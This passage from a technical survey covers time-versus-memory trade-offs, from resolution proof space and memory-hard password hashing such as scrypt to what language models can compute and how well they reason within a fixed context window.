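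Any resolution proof of length L can be rearranged to fit in space of order L/log L, by the same pebbling argument as the 1977 bound on Turing machines. Nordström describes formulas for which every proof needs at least that much space. If such a formula has a proof of a million clauses, a resolution-based solver needs room for roughly 50,000 clauses, ignoring constants, and with much less it can never finish, however long it runs. This limit applies only to resolution, so a program that reasons differently might still solve the formula. It also applies only to very small memories, because a solver with room for as many clauses as the size of the formula can always complete some proof, though possibly an exponentially long one.

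Trade-offs between proof length and space matter more for practical solvers. *Understanding Space in Proof Complexity* (2010) presents formulas that have a short proof and a proof that uses little space, but no short proof that uses little space. A solver that deletes too many clauses on such a formula may need a much longer proof. The formulas come from pebble games and were built to show this effect, so they are worst cases. According to the paper, much remains unknown about how these results relate to the memory use of real solvers.

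Theory and practice are also hard to compare because storing clauses takes time as well as memory. A solver has to check its stored clauses as it works, so a large collection slows every step. Practical solvers regularly delete clauses, but the analysis of clause learning in *Clause-Learning Algorithms with Many Restarts and Bounded-Width Resolution* (2014) depends on keeping every learned clause, and the paper suggests that some such assumption is probably necessary. According to *Too much information* (2022), it is still largely unclear whether deletion merely keeps the collection manageable or has a deeper benefit.

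### Functions designed to make saving memory expensive

Cryptographers can use an eavesdropper's limited memory as a defence. Raz turned parity learning into an encryption scheme in which the hidden string is the key. For a key of n bits, the memory bound is n²/25 bits, so a key of a million bits (125 kB) gives a bound of 5 GB. An eavesdropper with less memory than that cannot find the key even with unlimited computing power, provided that n is large enough for the theorem to apply and the users send fewer than exponentially many messages.

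Memory-hard functions protect passwords in a similar way. A website stores a scrambled version of each password, and a thief who steals the file can scramble guesses and compare the results. Custom chips compute simple scrambling functions very efficiently, but they have a much smaller advantage if each guess also needs a lot of memory. Percival designed the function scrypt for this purpose in *Stronger Key Derivation via Sequential Memory-Hard Functions*. Its core first computes a chain of n values, applying a hash function (a standard scrambling step) to each value to get the next. It then makes n lookups in the chain, and the result of each lookup determines where the next one goes.

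With n = 2^20 and 256-bit values, scrypt's chain of hashes takes 34 MB. An attacker could store only every hundredth value and recompute the others, which takes about fifty extra hash steps per lookup on average. The whole computation then takes about 26 times as long with a hundredth of the memory, so memory multiplied by time falls only to about a quarter of its original value. Storing even fewer values hardly reduces this product further. Checkpoints that recover a program's states in reverse order only double the time for a similar memory saving, because the order in which the states are needed is known in advance. The order of lookups in scrypt is unpredictable, and Alwen, Chen and colleagues point out in *Scrypt is Maximally Memory-Hard* that if it were known in advance, memory use summed over all steps could fall from order n² to order n^1.5.

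Alwen and colleagues found an error in Percival's analysis and gave a new proof that this total is always of order n² times the length of a value, even for attackers with many parallel processors. The bound still lets an attacker use less memory by taking more time. Blocki and Holman (2025), in *Data-Dependent Memory-Hard Functions*, note that scrypt can run with any number s of stored values in time of about n²/s. Companies sell custom chips that compute scrypt for cryptocurrencies such as Litecoin, although Percival designed it to resist such hardware.

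Newer functions aim to keep memory use high for most of the computation. *Sustained Space Complexity* (2017) constructs one that takes n steps and needs memory of order n/log n for a constant fraction of them, whatever the algorithm. No function of this kind can force more, because the 1977 pebbling method can always compute it with memory of order n/log n, though in exponential time. Blocki and Holman therefore penalize attackers who use less memory instead of ruling them out. An attacker who computes their function without holding memory of order n for order n steps must use almost n^2.5 memory in total, compared with n² for an honest user. When n is a million, this is nearly a thousand times as much, up to constant factors.

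All these proofs replace the hash function with a random oracle, an imaginary function whose outputs are random and that an attacker can evaluate only by querying it. A real hash function is a short, fixed program, and an attacker might find a shortcut through it. Alwen and colleagues explain that they need the idealisation because complexity theory is still far from proving strong lower bounds for ordinary programs. It is therefore a conjecture that computing the functions that protect passwords with less memory takes much more computation.

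## What can a language model compute with a fixed context window?

When a language model reasons in text, the length of its chain of thought acts as time and its context window as memory. *Rethinking Thinking Tokens* (Madaan, Didolkar and colleagues, 2025) notes that a model that reasons in rounds and passes only a short summary from each round to the next performs what complexity theorists call randomised space-bounded computation.

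Most language models are transformers, which compute each new token by looking up information at earlier positions through attention. Early proofs that transformers can carry out any computation relied on a window that held the input and the whole chain of thought. A computation of t steps on an input of n symbols then needed a window of about n + t tokens, so a model with a fixed window could make little use of extra time.

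### The window as a queue

Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, proved that the window only has to grow with the memory a computation needs. They write WINDOW[s(n)] for the class of yes-or-no problems that a transformer can solve with a window proportional to s(n) and a chain of any length. SPACE[s(n)] is the class that a Turing machine can solve with memory proportional to s(n). The theorem is

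WINDOW[s(n)] = SPACE[s(n)], whenever s(n) is at least n.

The number of weights and their precision stay the same for inputs of every length.

One half of the proof shows that a Turing machine can simulate the model. The machine stores the latest s(n) tokens and computes the next one using a similar amount of scratch space. It then appends the new token, deletes the oldest and clears the scratch space. The memory it needs therefore doesn't grow with the length of the chain.

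For the other half, Li and Wang use a Post machine, a finite control with a queue that Emil Post described in 1936. At each step the machine removes the symbol at the front and appends a symbol at the end. It can simulate a Turing machine by keeping the tape in the queue, with the symbol under the head at the front. Suppose the queue holds A B C D. To replace A with X and move right, the machine removes A and appends X, which leaves B C D X. To move back left to X, it has to move B, C and D to the end one at a time. With 1,000 symbols in the queue, one move left takes about 1,000 steps.

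A transformer with a full window works much like this queue, since the oldest token drops out whenever the model writes a new one. In Li and Wang's construction, each token represents a tape symbol and the state of the control. Attention fetches the symbol from the oldest token and the state from the newest. The rest of the network, which needs only one layer, contains the machine's rules and produces the next token. Only the positional encoding, which indicates how far back each token is, has to change for a longer window.

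Because of the rotations, simulating t steps of a Turing machine with s cells takes on the order of t × s tokens. A computation of a million steps in 1,000 cells could need about a billion tokens, which would take 231 days to generate at fifty tokens per second.

*Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers*, a second paper by Li and Wang (2025), removes most of this slowdown. It represents each tape as two stacks, one for the cells on each side of the head, and builds each stack from queues of increasing size. Most moves involve only the smallest queue, and the longer a queue is, the less often it is used. The slowdown per step falls to s^(6k/K), where k is the number of tapes and K is the number of attention heads multiplied by the number of layers. Li and Wang put K at 1,000 to 10,000 in modern models. With K = 6,000, two tapes and s = 1,000,000 cells, the slowdown is only a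 factor of 1.03, not counting constant factors.

*Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) also shortens the window. It proves that a looped transformer, which runs the same layers L times for each token, can work with a window proportional to s/L. By the space hierarchy theorem, the total memory cannot shrink this way for every problem, so the rest of the memory must be in the model's hidden state, the numbers it computes and keeps for each token in the window.

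Li and Wang's theorem requires a window at least as long as the input, because the model can read the input only while it is in the window. The input counts as memory here because it shares the window with the model's intermediate work. An algorithm that needs only a few counters to process a long document therefore still needs a window that can hold the document, unless a program outside the model keeps feeding it the document. If the input fits, a window polynomial in the input length is enough for all of PSPACE. By Williams's theorem, about √(t log t) tokens are enough for a computation of t steps, though the simulation takes exponential time.

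### One model and inputs of any length

Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, object that theorems of this kind describe a family of models, with longer windows for longer inputs, rather than a single model. They compare this to electronic circuits, where a computable problem can be solved by a different circuit for each input length, but no single circuit accepts inputs of every length. A system is Turing-complete if it can be set up to compute anything a Turing machine can, and a Turing machine accepts inputs of any length. A deployed model has a fixed window of N tokens, so what it can do with a longer input depends on its context management.

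Cui and colleagues consider only simple rules for context management, which store text in queues and move a fixed number of tokens at a time. If a rule could run Python programs, the system would be Turing-complete whatever the model did.

A system that summarises old text fills the window with input, has the model replace the contents with a short summary, and uses the freed space for the next stretch of input. It reads the input once, from left to right, and between stretches it keeps only what fits in the window. Cui and colleagues prove that such a system needs only constant space, so it can recognise only regular languages, the sets of strings that a finite automaton can recognise. For example, it cannot decide for strings of every length whether the text before a marker is identical to the text after it, because once the first part is long enough, two different versions of it must lead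 to the same summary.

An appending system keeps the whole text and moves the window along it. At each step, the model reads the first N tokens and generates a new one, which the system adds to the end of the text before deleting the first token. The text stays at its original length of n tokens, and the model can pass through it as many times as necessary, rewriting it each time. This is again a Post machine, but the queue is now outside the window. Cui and colleagues prove that the system can solve exactly the problems that a Turing machine can solve in space proportional to n, and that a window of two tokens is enough.

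The appending system cannot use more memory than the input provides, because it deletes one token for each one it adds. If the model may write two tokens per step, the text can grow without limit. Dale Schuurmans and colleagues showed in 2024 that such a system is Turing-complete, even if each step depends on only two tokens. Schuurmans had earlier argued that a fixed model becomes Turing-complete when it can read and write an external memory. He tested a real language model on every single-step operation this requires, and it could perform them all.

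The Turing-complete systems have unbounded state. Their extra power comes from storage outside the window, and a longer chain of thought alone would not provide it. Many coding assistants combine several of these methods. For example, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI can summarise old text when the window fills up, but they can also write files and run programs, so the constant-space result does not apply to them.

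Cui and colleagues do not dispute the mathematics of the family theorems, which they regard as useful bounds on resources. Both results imply the same limit on scaling compute alone. Given enough tokens, a model with only its context window can carry out any computation whose input and working fit in that window, but it cannot carry out computations that need more space, however many tokens it uses.

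### How much fits

Constant space is enough to solve any problem with a maximum input size, because such a problem has finitely many inputs and is therefore regular. Examples include standard Sudoku puzzles and positions on a chessboard. For these problems, whether a fixed memory is sufficient depends on its size.

A deterministic system with bounded state must eventually loop, but this places no practical limit on the length of a useful chain. A window of 8,192 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 100,000^8,192, or 10^40,960, possible contents. A model writing fifty tokens per second since the beginning of the universe would have produced only about 2 × 10^19 tokens.

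The amount of information in the window is a much tighter limit. Those 8,192 tokens can hold at most 136,000 bits, or 17 kB. A window of a million tokens can hold about 2 MB, as much as one of the smallest tables in the Stockfish tests. The KV cache is far larger but holds no information beyond the text.

For the 8-puzzle, 17 kB is too little for breadth-first search, even at one bit for each of the 181,440 positions. The path-only search would fit easily, but it goes through more than ten million sequences. Even if each took only one token, the model would need more than two days at fifty tokens per second.

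### Erasing finished reasoning

An ordinary chain of thought fills the context window with intermediate steps that the model no longer needs. *PENCIL* (Yang, Srebro and colleagues, 2025) points out that these steps can also make it harder for the model to find what it does need, even before the window is full. The paper's method, also called PENCIL, lets the model erase finished reasoning. The model writes one marker when it begins a subproblem, a second between the intermediate steps and the result, and a third after the result. When the third marker appears, a fixed rule deletes the intermediate steps and all three markers but keeps the result.

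Subproblems can contain further subproblems, like function calls in a program. For example, to decide whether a logical formula has a solution, the model can set a variable to true and work through everything that follows. If it finds no solution, it keeps only that result, erases the rest and tries false. As in depth-first search, it has to store only the current branch of the search.

Yang and colleagues measured the saving on formulas with ten variables. For SAT, the longest text the model had to keep fell from 13,804 tokens to 2,507. For quantified formulas, which ask whether a solution exists for every setting of certain variables, it fell from 151,661 to 649.

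They then trained small transformers with a window of 2,048 tokens, with and without the erasing rule. On SAT with ten variables, the version with erasing answered all 100 test problems correctly, while the ordinary version got 50% right, no better than guessing. On Einstein's puzzle, where the solver uses clues to work out who lives in each of five houses and which pet they own, the scores were 97% with erasing and 25% without. The ordinary chains on this puzzle could run to 151,192 tokens, so most of their text was outside the window. The comparison therefore shows how much it helps to choose what to keep when the window is too small, not whether erasing beats a window large enough for everything. With no limit on the window, the ordinary version could also learn to solve smaller quantified formulas, but it needed more computation in training.

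Yang and colleagues also prove that PENCIL can simulate a Turing machine that runs for T steps and uses S cells by generating on the order of T tokens, with a window proportional to S. The model summarises its state and erases the earlier text only when the text is twice as long as the state it has to keep. Each summary then uses no more tokens than the model has written since the last one, so the total stays proportional to T. If the model summarised its state after every token, it would write up to S tokens each time and multiply its running time by S.

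The proof uses numbers whose precision grows with the size of the problem. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) obtains the same time and memory with the 16-bit numbers that real models use, for windows of up to about 10^38 tokens. The model's depth and width have to grow slightly, with the logarithm of the memory it simulates. *Reasoning with Context Management and External Memory* (2026) combines PENCIL's erasing rule with an external memory, which removes the bound on total storage.

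### A short memory for a long text

Sometimes a model needs to remember very little of what it has written, as long as it remembers the right things. *A Hierarchical Language Model with Predictable Scaling Laws and Provable Benefits* (Gaitonde, Koehler and colleagues, 2026) studies an artificial language where this is exactly true. Each text comes from a tree of plus and minus signs. The root's sign is random, and each node below it copies its parent's sign with a fixed probability and otherwise draws a new one at random. Higher nodes therefore influence lower ones, much as a document's topic influences its chapters, paragraphs and sentences. The signs at the bottom of the tree form the text.

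A model that sees only recent signs can imitate local patterns but gradually loses information about the upper levels of the tree. In a true text, the signs tend to match the root, so their sum is often far from zero. In a text generated with a short window, some stretches are mostly positive and others mostly negative, so they cancel out. For a tree with three branches at each node and a copying probability of 0.9, the variance of the sum falls by a factor of about 2.4 each time the window shrinks to a third of its length. To come close to the true variance, the window has to grow in proportion to the text.

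If the model can also write notes that do not count as part of the text, it needs only memory proportional to the logarithm of the text's length. In its notes, it records the signs on the path from the root to its current position, which is enough to sample the next sign with the right probability. Gaitonde and colleagues trained transformers on texts of 6,561 signs. With notes, a window of 64 tokens was enough to come close to the true statistics.

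They also tested a version with 4,096 symbols in three colours, where each node must differ from its parent. Models with short windows and no notes almost never wrote a text that a valid tree could produce, but those with notes almost always did.

These models need little extra time because the notes are short. They succeed with a small window because, in this language, a short summary of the text so far contains everything relevant to the rest. A document full of unrelated facts has no such summary if a reader may later ask about any of them.

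### Models with a fixed-size state

Recurrent and state-space language models compress everything they have read into a fixed-size state and update it after each token, so they don't need a growing KV cache. *Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) proves that a two-layer transformer can copy strings of exponential length, while a fixed-state model can copy only as much as the size of its state allows. This limit follows from the same counting argument as for the 1,000 bits in the previous section. In tests of trained language models, transformers were also far better than fixed-state models at copying text and retrieving information from it.

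A longer chain of thought does not remove this limit. *A Comparative Analysis of Attention versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning* (2026) reports a 2024 proof by Wen and colleagues that recurrent models whose memory grows more slowly than the input cannot retrieve items from that input, even with a chain of thought. By the time the model starts to reason, its memory has lost some of the text.

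Later experiments measured how recall depends on the size of the state. They used associative recall, a task in which the model reads a list of pairs and then must give the partner of one item. *Chain-of-Thought and Compressed Looped Transformers* (2026) trained a model with a fixed-size state on lists of different lengths. Accuracy rose with the size of the state, and longer lists needed a larger state to reach the same accuracy. A transformer with full attention averaged at least 99.9% accuracy for every list length.

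*Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) tests fixed-state models at the scale of real language models. The number of pairs the models recalled correctly grew roughly in proportion to the size of the state, which serves as their working memory. Adding parameters, which store knowledge, made comparatively little difference when the state stayed the same size. Copying followed a similar pattern.

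A transformer with a fixed sliding window is also a fixed-state model, as *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling* (2026) points out, and the same kind of limit applies to it. It has the advantage of exact lookup for anything still in the window, but it keeps nothing directly from further back.

Many recent models combine both designs. Qwen3.5, for example, has three layers with a fixed-size state for every layer with full attention. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) tests the two memories separately. After a hybrid model had read a text, the experimenters kept either the KV cache or the recurrent state, reset the other and asked a question about the text. They conclude that the model cannot look things up in the recurrent state, though the state can still help direct attention. *Expressivity-Efficiency Tradeoffs for Hybrid Sequence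 Models* (2026) constructs a recall task in which a state-space layer extracts a control variable from the text. The attention layers then need a window whose size depends on the size of the vocabulary but not on the length of the text.

### What training finds

The theorems about what transformers can compute prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. Li and Wang set the weights of their model by hand. Brösamle and Eckstein note that transformers are hard to train even on finite automata, which they prove a transformer can imitate.

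They tested the gap on Sudoku by training small transformers to imitate a depth-first search program. One version kept its whole chain of thought in the window, while the other wrote down the state of the search after every 512 tokens and continued from that summary alone. Six layers were enough for the version with summaries. The version without them, trained on chains of up to 16,384 tokens, began to fail well before that length. Increasing its depth to eight layers fixed this, but switching from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers had almost no effect.

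A larger model with summaries, trained only on puzzles that needed at most 4,096 tokens, solved 99.96% of 10,000 test puzzles. It also solved 92 of the 100 hardest, each of which took between one million and nine million tokens. The model had therefore learned to reason hundreds or even thousands of times longer than in training without using more memory. Brösamle and Eckstein attribute this to the search program, which needs the same amount of memory for easy and hard Sudokus.

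In the experiments with PENCIL, the hierarchical language and Sudoku, the researchers generated the training texts with a known algorithm, which also determined what the model should keep and what it should discard. A model used on an unfamiliar problem has to select what to keep without such an algorithm.

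## Do language models keep improving when they reason longer in a fixed context?

General reasoning models gain accuracy on competition mathematics over chains of more than 100,000 tokens with only 4,000 to 8,000 tokens in context at a time, even without an algorithm to determine what stays in context. They do worse when the context is much smaller or when a task needs text that has already dropped out of it.

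### Reasoning in chunks

*The Markovian Thinker* (Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a method called Delethink. The model reads the question and writes up to 8,192 tokens. If it has not finished, a program clears the context and starts a new one with the question, the first hundred tokens of the reasoning (which may contain a plan) and the last 4,096. The model then writes up to 4,096 more tokens, and the process repeats. The program also deletes the KV cache at each restart, so only this text, less than 9 kB, carries over. With four restarts, the model can write 8,192 + 4 × 4,096 tokens, or about 24,000.

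They used reinforcement learning, which strengthens reasoning that leads to correct answers, to train two versions of R1-Distill 1.5B, a small reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. One version used Delethink, and the other wrote one ordinary chain of thought of up to 24,000 tokens. Both trained on the same set of about 40,000 mathematics problems for 1,000 steps, with the same limit on total tokens. The ordinary version had a higher peak memory because it could see up to 24,000 tokens at once, while the Delethink version could see at most a third as many.

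The Delethink version scored higher than the ordinary version on three mathematics competitions (AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025). It matched or slightly beat the ordinary version on science questions and programming problems, which were not part of the training. A third version, trained to write an ordinary chain of at most 8,192 tokens, scored 5.5% lower than Delethink. It had the same peak context as Delethink but a third of the tokens, so the difference measures the combined effect of extra time in training and in use, with memory held fixed.

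Delethink needs fewer operations than an ordinary chain only after about 30,000 tokens, because the model reads each carried-over token a second time. At a million tokens, it needs 17 times fewer. Training with Delethink was already faster at 24,000 tokens, taking 215 seconds per step compared with 248.5, because smaller caches let each chip work on more chains at once. This raised each chip's output from 6,000 to 8,500 tokens per second.

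### Beyond the trained length

After training, Aghajohari and colleagues raised the token limit without changing the weights. The ordinary versions stopped improving at about the length they had trained for. The Delethink version kept improving from 24,000 to 128,000 tokens, and it solved some AIME 2025 problems only after reasoning for as many as 140,000 tokens. This gain came from extra computation time alone, because the context never grew.

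The ordinary versions may plateau because they have learned to finish by a certain length, rather than because a long context harms their reasoning, so the plateau is weaker evidence about memory than it looks. When the researchers ran the ordinary 24,000-token version in Delethink's chunks, without any more training, its accuracy on AIME 2025 rose by nearly four points, almost as much as it had gained from all its reinforcement learning. They suspect that a short context makes the model keep working as if it still had plenty of room. The gain was smaller with chunks twice as long.

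Forcing a model to continue an ordinary chain of reasoning does not help. In one test, whenever the model finished early, a program removed its final answer, added the word "Wait" and let it continue with the rest of the text still in context. As the average chain grew from 17,000 to 25,000 tokens, accuracy on AIME 2024 fell. In one example, the model reached the correct answer three times, then reconsidered parts it had already settled and ended with a wrong answer.

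The largest of the three R1-Distill models gained least from reasoning in chunks. Without special training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 29.3% on AIME 2024 with an ordinary chain of up to 32,000 tokens and 37.2% in chunks. The 7-billion version rose from 54.4% to 64.1%, and the 14-billion version from 68.9% to 71.8%. On AIME 2025, the 14-billion version scored practically the same with either method. Each method used its own procedure for long runs, so the two methods may have used different numbers of tokens.

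In a last training run, Aghajohari and colleagues raised the limit to 23 chunks, or about 96,000 tokens, again with a context of 8,192. They trained the existing Delethink version for 150 more steps on harder problems. It then reached 49% on AIME 2024, with solutions averaging 36,000 tokens, and did at least as well as the earlier version with a limit of 128,000. The harder problems may account for part of this improvement. The researchers didn't train an ordinary version for comparison because it would have cost too much at this length. They estimated from the time of single training steps that training at an average length of 94,000 tokens takes 27 H100-months (months of work for one Nvidia H100 chip) with ordinary chains and 7 with Delethink.

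### How much the model has to carry over

Aghajohari and colleagues tested how much recent text Delethink needs to carry from one chunk of reasoning to the next. They varied this carryover from about 1,000 to 7,000 tokens, with the chunk size fixed at 8,192 and the total at about 44,000, using models that had no training for this. The accuracy of the three R1-Distill models hardly changed, so a thousand tokens were enough for them. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a larger model, did clearly better with a larger carryover on AIME and on programming problems. It had trained with a context of 256,000 tokens, compared with 32,000 for the R1-Distill models, and its chains of reasoning on these tasks were much longer than on science questions.

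With chunks of about 4,000 tokens, the 7-billion-parameter R1-Distill model also benefited from a larger carryover on most tasks. With chunks of 2,000 tokens, the R1-Distill models almost never finished within the limit and were usually much less accurate than with an ordinary chain.

Training improved accuracy with small contexts but did not make them equal to larger ones. When the researchers trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model with a total of 24,000 tokens and different chunk sizes, it did almost as well with 4,000-token chunks as with 8,000-token ones. With 2,000-token chunks, it was more accurate than before training but stayed well behind throughout.

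Large models needed larger chunks. GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, kept nearly all its accuracy with 16,384-token chunks but was less accurate with 8,192-token ones. On a set of difficult science questions, it solved 161 when reasoning in chunks and 159 when reasoning in an ordinary chain. A question counted as solved if most of the model's attempts gave the right answer.

Crosswords were a test meant to make Delethink fail. The program always keeps the question, which includes the clues, but it keeps the words found so far only if the model repeats them near the end of a chunk. Without special training, GPT-OSS 120B and Qwen3-30B-A3B did about as well in chunks as with an ordinary chain on 7-by-7 puzzles, but they did worse in chunks on 14-by-14 puzzles.

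Aghajohari and colleagues point out that the grid and its entries can exceed the carryover. But a filled 14-by-14 grid has only 196 squares and should fit into a few hundred tokens. More likely, the models did not write the current grid in the part of their text that carries over. In that case, training could help without any more memory, but nobody has tested this by training them on crosswords.

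### The exchange rate of a sliding window

*Prefix Sliding for efficient test-time scaling* (Muennighoff, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures both accuracy and the number of tokens, which allows a rough estimate of how much extra computation makes up for less memory. The method keeps the prompt and a window of the most recent tokens, discarding the oldest token in the window whenever the model writes a new one. The paper applies it to Qwen3-1.7B without further training, using windows of different sizes to vary peak memory, and averages 64 runs per benchmark. The GPQA columns show results on difficult science questions. The speed is for one H100 chip working on many chains of 32,000 tokens.

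| Window | AIME 2025 accuracy | AIME tokens | GPQA accuracy | GPQA tokens | Tokens per second |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2,048 | 27.7% | 47,643 | 35.9% | 30,107 | 8,973 |
| 4,096 | 33.9% | 29,943 | 37.0% | 16,707 | 5,479 |
| 8,192 | 35.8% | 19,373 | 38.0% | 13,605 | 3,291 |
| 16,384 | 35.3% | 19,872 | 38.2% | 14,378 | 2,441 |
| Full chain | 34.2% | 19,158 | 37.6% | 11,403 | 1,477 |

On AIME 2025, a window of 4,096 tokens gave almost the same accuracy as the full chain, but the model wrote 1.6 times as many tokens. The full chain averaged 19,158 tokens, so the window held about a fifth of it. On GPQA, the model wrote about 1.5 times as many tokens with the window and was slightly less accurate. On MATH500, a set of easier mathematics problems, it wrote 1.2 times as many, but those chains averaged only 6,056 tokens, so the window discarded much less.

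On AIME 2025, the model needed almost no extra tokens with an 8,192-token window. With a 4,096-token window, it needed about 1.6 times as many tokens as with the full chain to make up for the lost context. With a 2,048-token window, it wrote 2.5 times as many and still scored 6.5 points lower. It presumably spent many of those tokens working out again what had left the window.

Using the smaller memory often takes less time. With a 4,096-token window, the chip produced 3.7 times as many tokens per second as with the full chain, which more than offset the extra tokens. Muennighoff and colleagues report that the method made existing models about three times as fast at the same accuracy. Much of this speedup comes from fitting more chains onto one chip, so a single user with their own chip would gain less.

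Prefix Sliding also keeps some information beyond the visible text. Delethink recomputes the cache from the carried-over text, whereas Prefix Sliding keeps the cached values of tokens in the window. The model computed those values when older tokens were still in view, so the values may contain traces of them. In practice, the model can draw on about one and a half windows of text.

Programming needed a larger window. On LiveCodeBench programming problems, the model had a total limit of 262,144 tokens and matched the full chain only with a window of at least 16,384. After looking at its answers, Muennighoff and colleagues concluded that this was probably because the model began to write a function, then reasoned in the comments, sometimes for thousands of tokens. When it returned to the code, the beginning of the function had left the window. They expect training to teach the model to write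 shorter comments.

They also trained models at nearly equal peak memory. One used full attention and had to stop after 8,192 tokens, while the other used a sliding window of 8,192 tokens and could continue. The sliding-window model wrote much longer chains and earned higher rewards in training. Extra time therefore helped in what is close to a direct test of scaling compute alone.

The same paper compares Prefix Sliding with restarts like Delethink's, with summaries, and with a window that does not keep the prompt. All four methods used a 4,096-token window on AIME 2025. Prefix Sliding gave the best accuracy for a given thinking time. The window without the prompt stopped improving early because the model no longer had the problem statement. But the restarts carried over only 256 tokens, a sixteenth of what Delethink normally keeps. Muennighoff and colleagues chose this number in a test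 with a single restart and say that longer runs may need a different one. The comparison therefore does not show how Delethink would do with its usual carryover.

### Choosing what to keep

Delethink and Prefix Sliding keep recent text whatever it contains. Other methods let the model select or rewrite what it keeps. Madaan and colleagues tested this with Parallel-Distill-Refine. In each round, the model writes several drafts in parallel and condenses them into a short workspace. The next round begins with only the question and that workspace, and the last round produces a single answer. A simpler version, Sequential Refinement, repeatedly revises one draft.

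The paper counts both sequential tokens, which are those on the path to the final answer, and total tokens, which also include discarded drafts. With about 49,000 sequential tokens and up to 16,000 thinking tokens per call, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 76.9% on AIME 2024 with an ordinary chain of thought, 81.5% with Sequential Refinement and 86.7% with Parallel-Distill-Refine. However, Parallel-Distill-Refine used many more tokens in total.

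At equal total tokens, Parallel-Distill-Refine loses its advantage in accuracy over Sequential Refinement. With 442,000 tokens, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 90.6% with the parallel method and 90.4% with the sequential one. The parallel method needed only 172,000 sequential tokens, so it would finish sooner. But drafts written at the same time each need their own KV cache, so the sequential method is the better guide to how a system with little memory and plenty of time would perform.

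The contents of the workspace can matter as much as the extra tokens. In one configuration on AIME 2025, o3-mini scored 83.5% when each round received a summary of all drafts and 72.1% when it received two drafts chosen at random, with the same number of rounds and drafts and the same thinking limit. In another test, when the researchers used the answer key to pass on only incorrect drafts, accuracy dropped sharply. It fell more for o3-mini than for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which seems better at recognising its own mistakes. A bounded workspace can therefore carry errors from round to round, and further rounds do not reliably remove them.

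Training in the same format made the workspace more useful. After ordinary reinforcement learning, an 8-billion-parameter model using Parallel-Distill-Refine with 65,536 sequential tokens scored 75.8% on AIME 2024. Additional training that included a round of drafting and refining raised this to 80.8%. The same training raised the model's score with an ordinary chain of reasoning only from 67.5% to 70%, so the model had probably learned to use the workspace better as well as to solve problems better.

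### Compressing the cache

A method can also compress reasoning inside the model instead of rewriting it as text. *LightThinker++* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier method, LightThinker. After writing each paragraph of reasoning, the model compresses it into a few special tokens, nine for the Qwen model, and deletes the original. The cached values of these tokens serve as a summary. The context still grows with each paragraph, but much more slowly.

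For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, LightThinker cut the peak context from 4,336 tokens to 1,289, averaged over four benchmarks. Accuracy barely changed (62.8% compared with 62.9%), and the model finished the tests in 10.2 hours instead of 13.7. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a similar cut lowered accuracy from 71.3% to 66.9%. Each comparison held the base model, the training problems and the batch size fixed. Both models wrote 13% to 15% fewer tokens with compression, so the Llama model did not use extra time to make up for the lost information.

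One failure on a school arithmetic problem shows how such a loss happens. The model needed the numbers 8,000, 4,000 and 24,000, but its second compression kept only the last two. Its final answer was wrong, although it had already found the correct one. With fewer special tokens per paragraph, the model compressed more often, wrote more tokens and was usually less accurate.

KV-cache compression removes individual tokens, rather than whole paragraphs, from the cache. One method, H2O, ranks the tokens by importance and needs no training. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, it lowered the Qwen model's peak context to 972 tokens and its accuracy to 61.1%. It also made the run 51% longer at the same batch size, because ranking the tokens adds time to every step without adding any reasoning. On the Llama model, the run took 72% longer.

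Dynamic Memory Sparsification, from *Inference-Time Hyper-Scaling with KV Cache Compression* (Łańcucki and colleagues, 2025), trains the model to choose which tokens to evict from its cache. According to Aghajohari and colleagues, the model learns this by imitating its original predictions under a penalty that favours a smaller cache. The memory saved can go to a longer chain of reasoning or to more chains at once, so a comparison has to fix both the cache size and the number of tokens to show what extra time contributes.

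LightThinker++ addresses the loss of detail by making compression reversible. At the end of each step, the model writes a short summary, and a program moves the full text out of the context. The model can later reopen a step to recover a detail, then close it again. Zhu and colleagues report results relative to a model trained on the full reasoning. When set up for speed, the method lowered peak context by 69.9% at about the same accuracy. When set up for accuracy, it lowered the peak by 45% and raised the average score by 2.42 points.

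These results are stronger evidence that a small context window is enough than that a small memory is enough. The program keeps every step in external storage, which grows with the chain, so the whole system does not have bounded state.

### Stored examples that shorten the reasoning

Conversely, a system with more stored knowledge may need less computation time. In *Memory Augmentation Unlocks Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected solved problems in advance and condensed them into notes on the type of problem, its constraints and the steps that mattered. For each new question, a program finds similar notes and adds them to the prompt. The model reads them all at once, which is much faster per token than writing.

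They tested Qwen2.5-7B with an ordinary chain of thought, with a prompt for brief drafts only, and with brief drafts plus the stored notes. The model's weights were the same in all three cases.

| Benchmark | Ordinary chain: accuracy, tokens written | Brief drafts: accuracy, tokens written | Drafts and notes: accuracy, tokens written | Tokens read with notes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 91.4%, 299 | 67.9%, 51 | 89.3%, 187 | 1,162 |
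| MATH (competition problems) | 72.8%, 569 | 43.0%, 100 | 71.0%, 460 | 1,773 |
| BBH (mixed reasoning) | 60.8%, 321 | 41.0%, 46 | 70.5%, 143 | 983 |

Compared with an ordinary chain, the model read about 5 to 15 more tokens for each token it avoided writing. It answered 1.14 to 1.49 times as fast, not counting the search for notes, and was almost ten points more accurate on BBH. Saving this time requires working memory as well as stored knowledge, because the notes occupy the context. On MATH, the prompt and reasoning together grew from 675 to 2,233 tokens.

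Searching for notes can take as much time as the notes save. On MATH, the notes saved about 0.63 seconds per question, but the most accurate search method took about 0.68 seconds. Zhang and colleagues say the method remains faster overall on every benchmark, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. A simple keyword search takes only a millisecond and loses 1.6 points of accuracy on a 500-problem subset of MATH.

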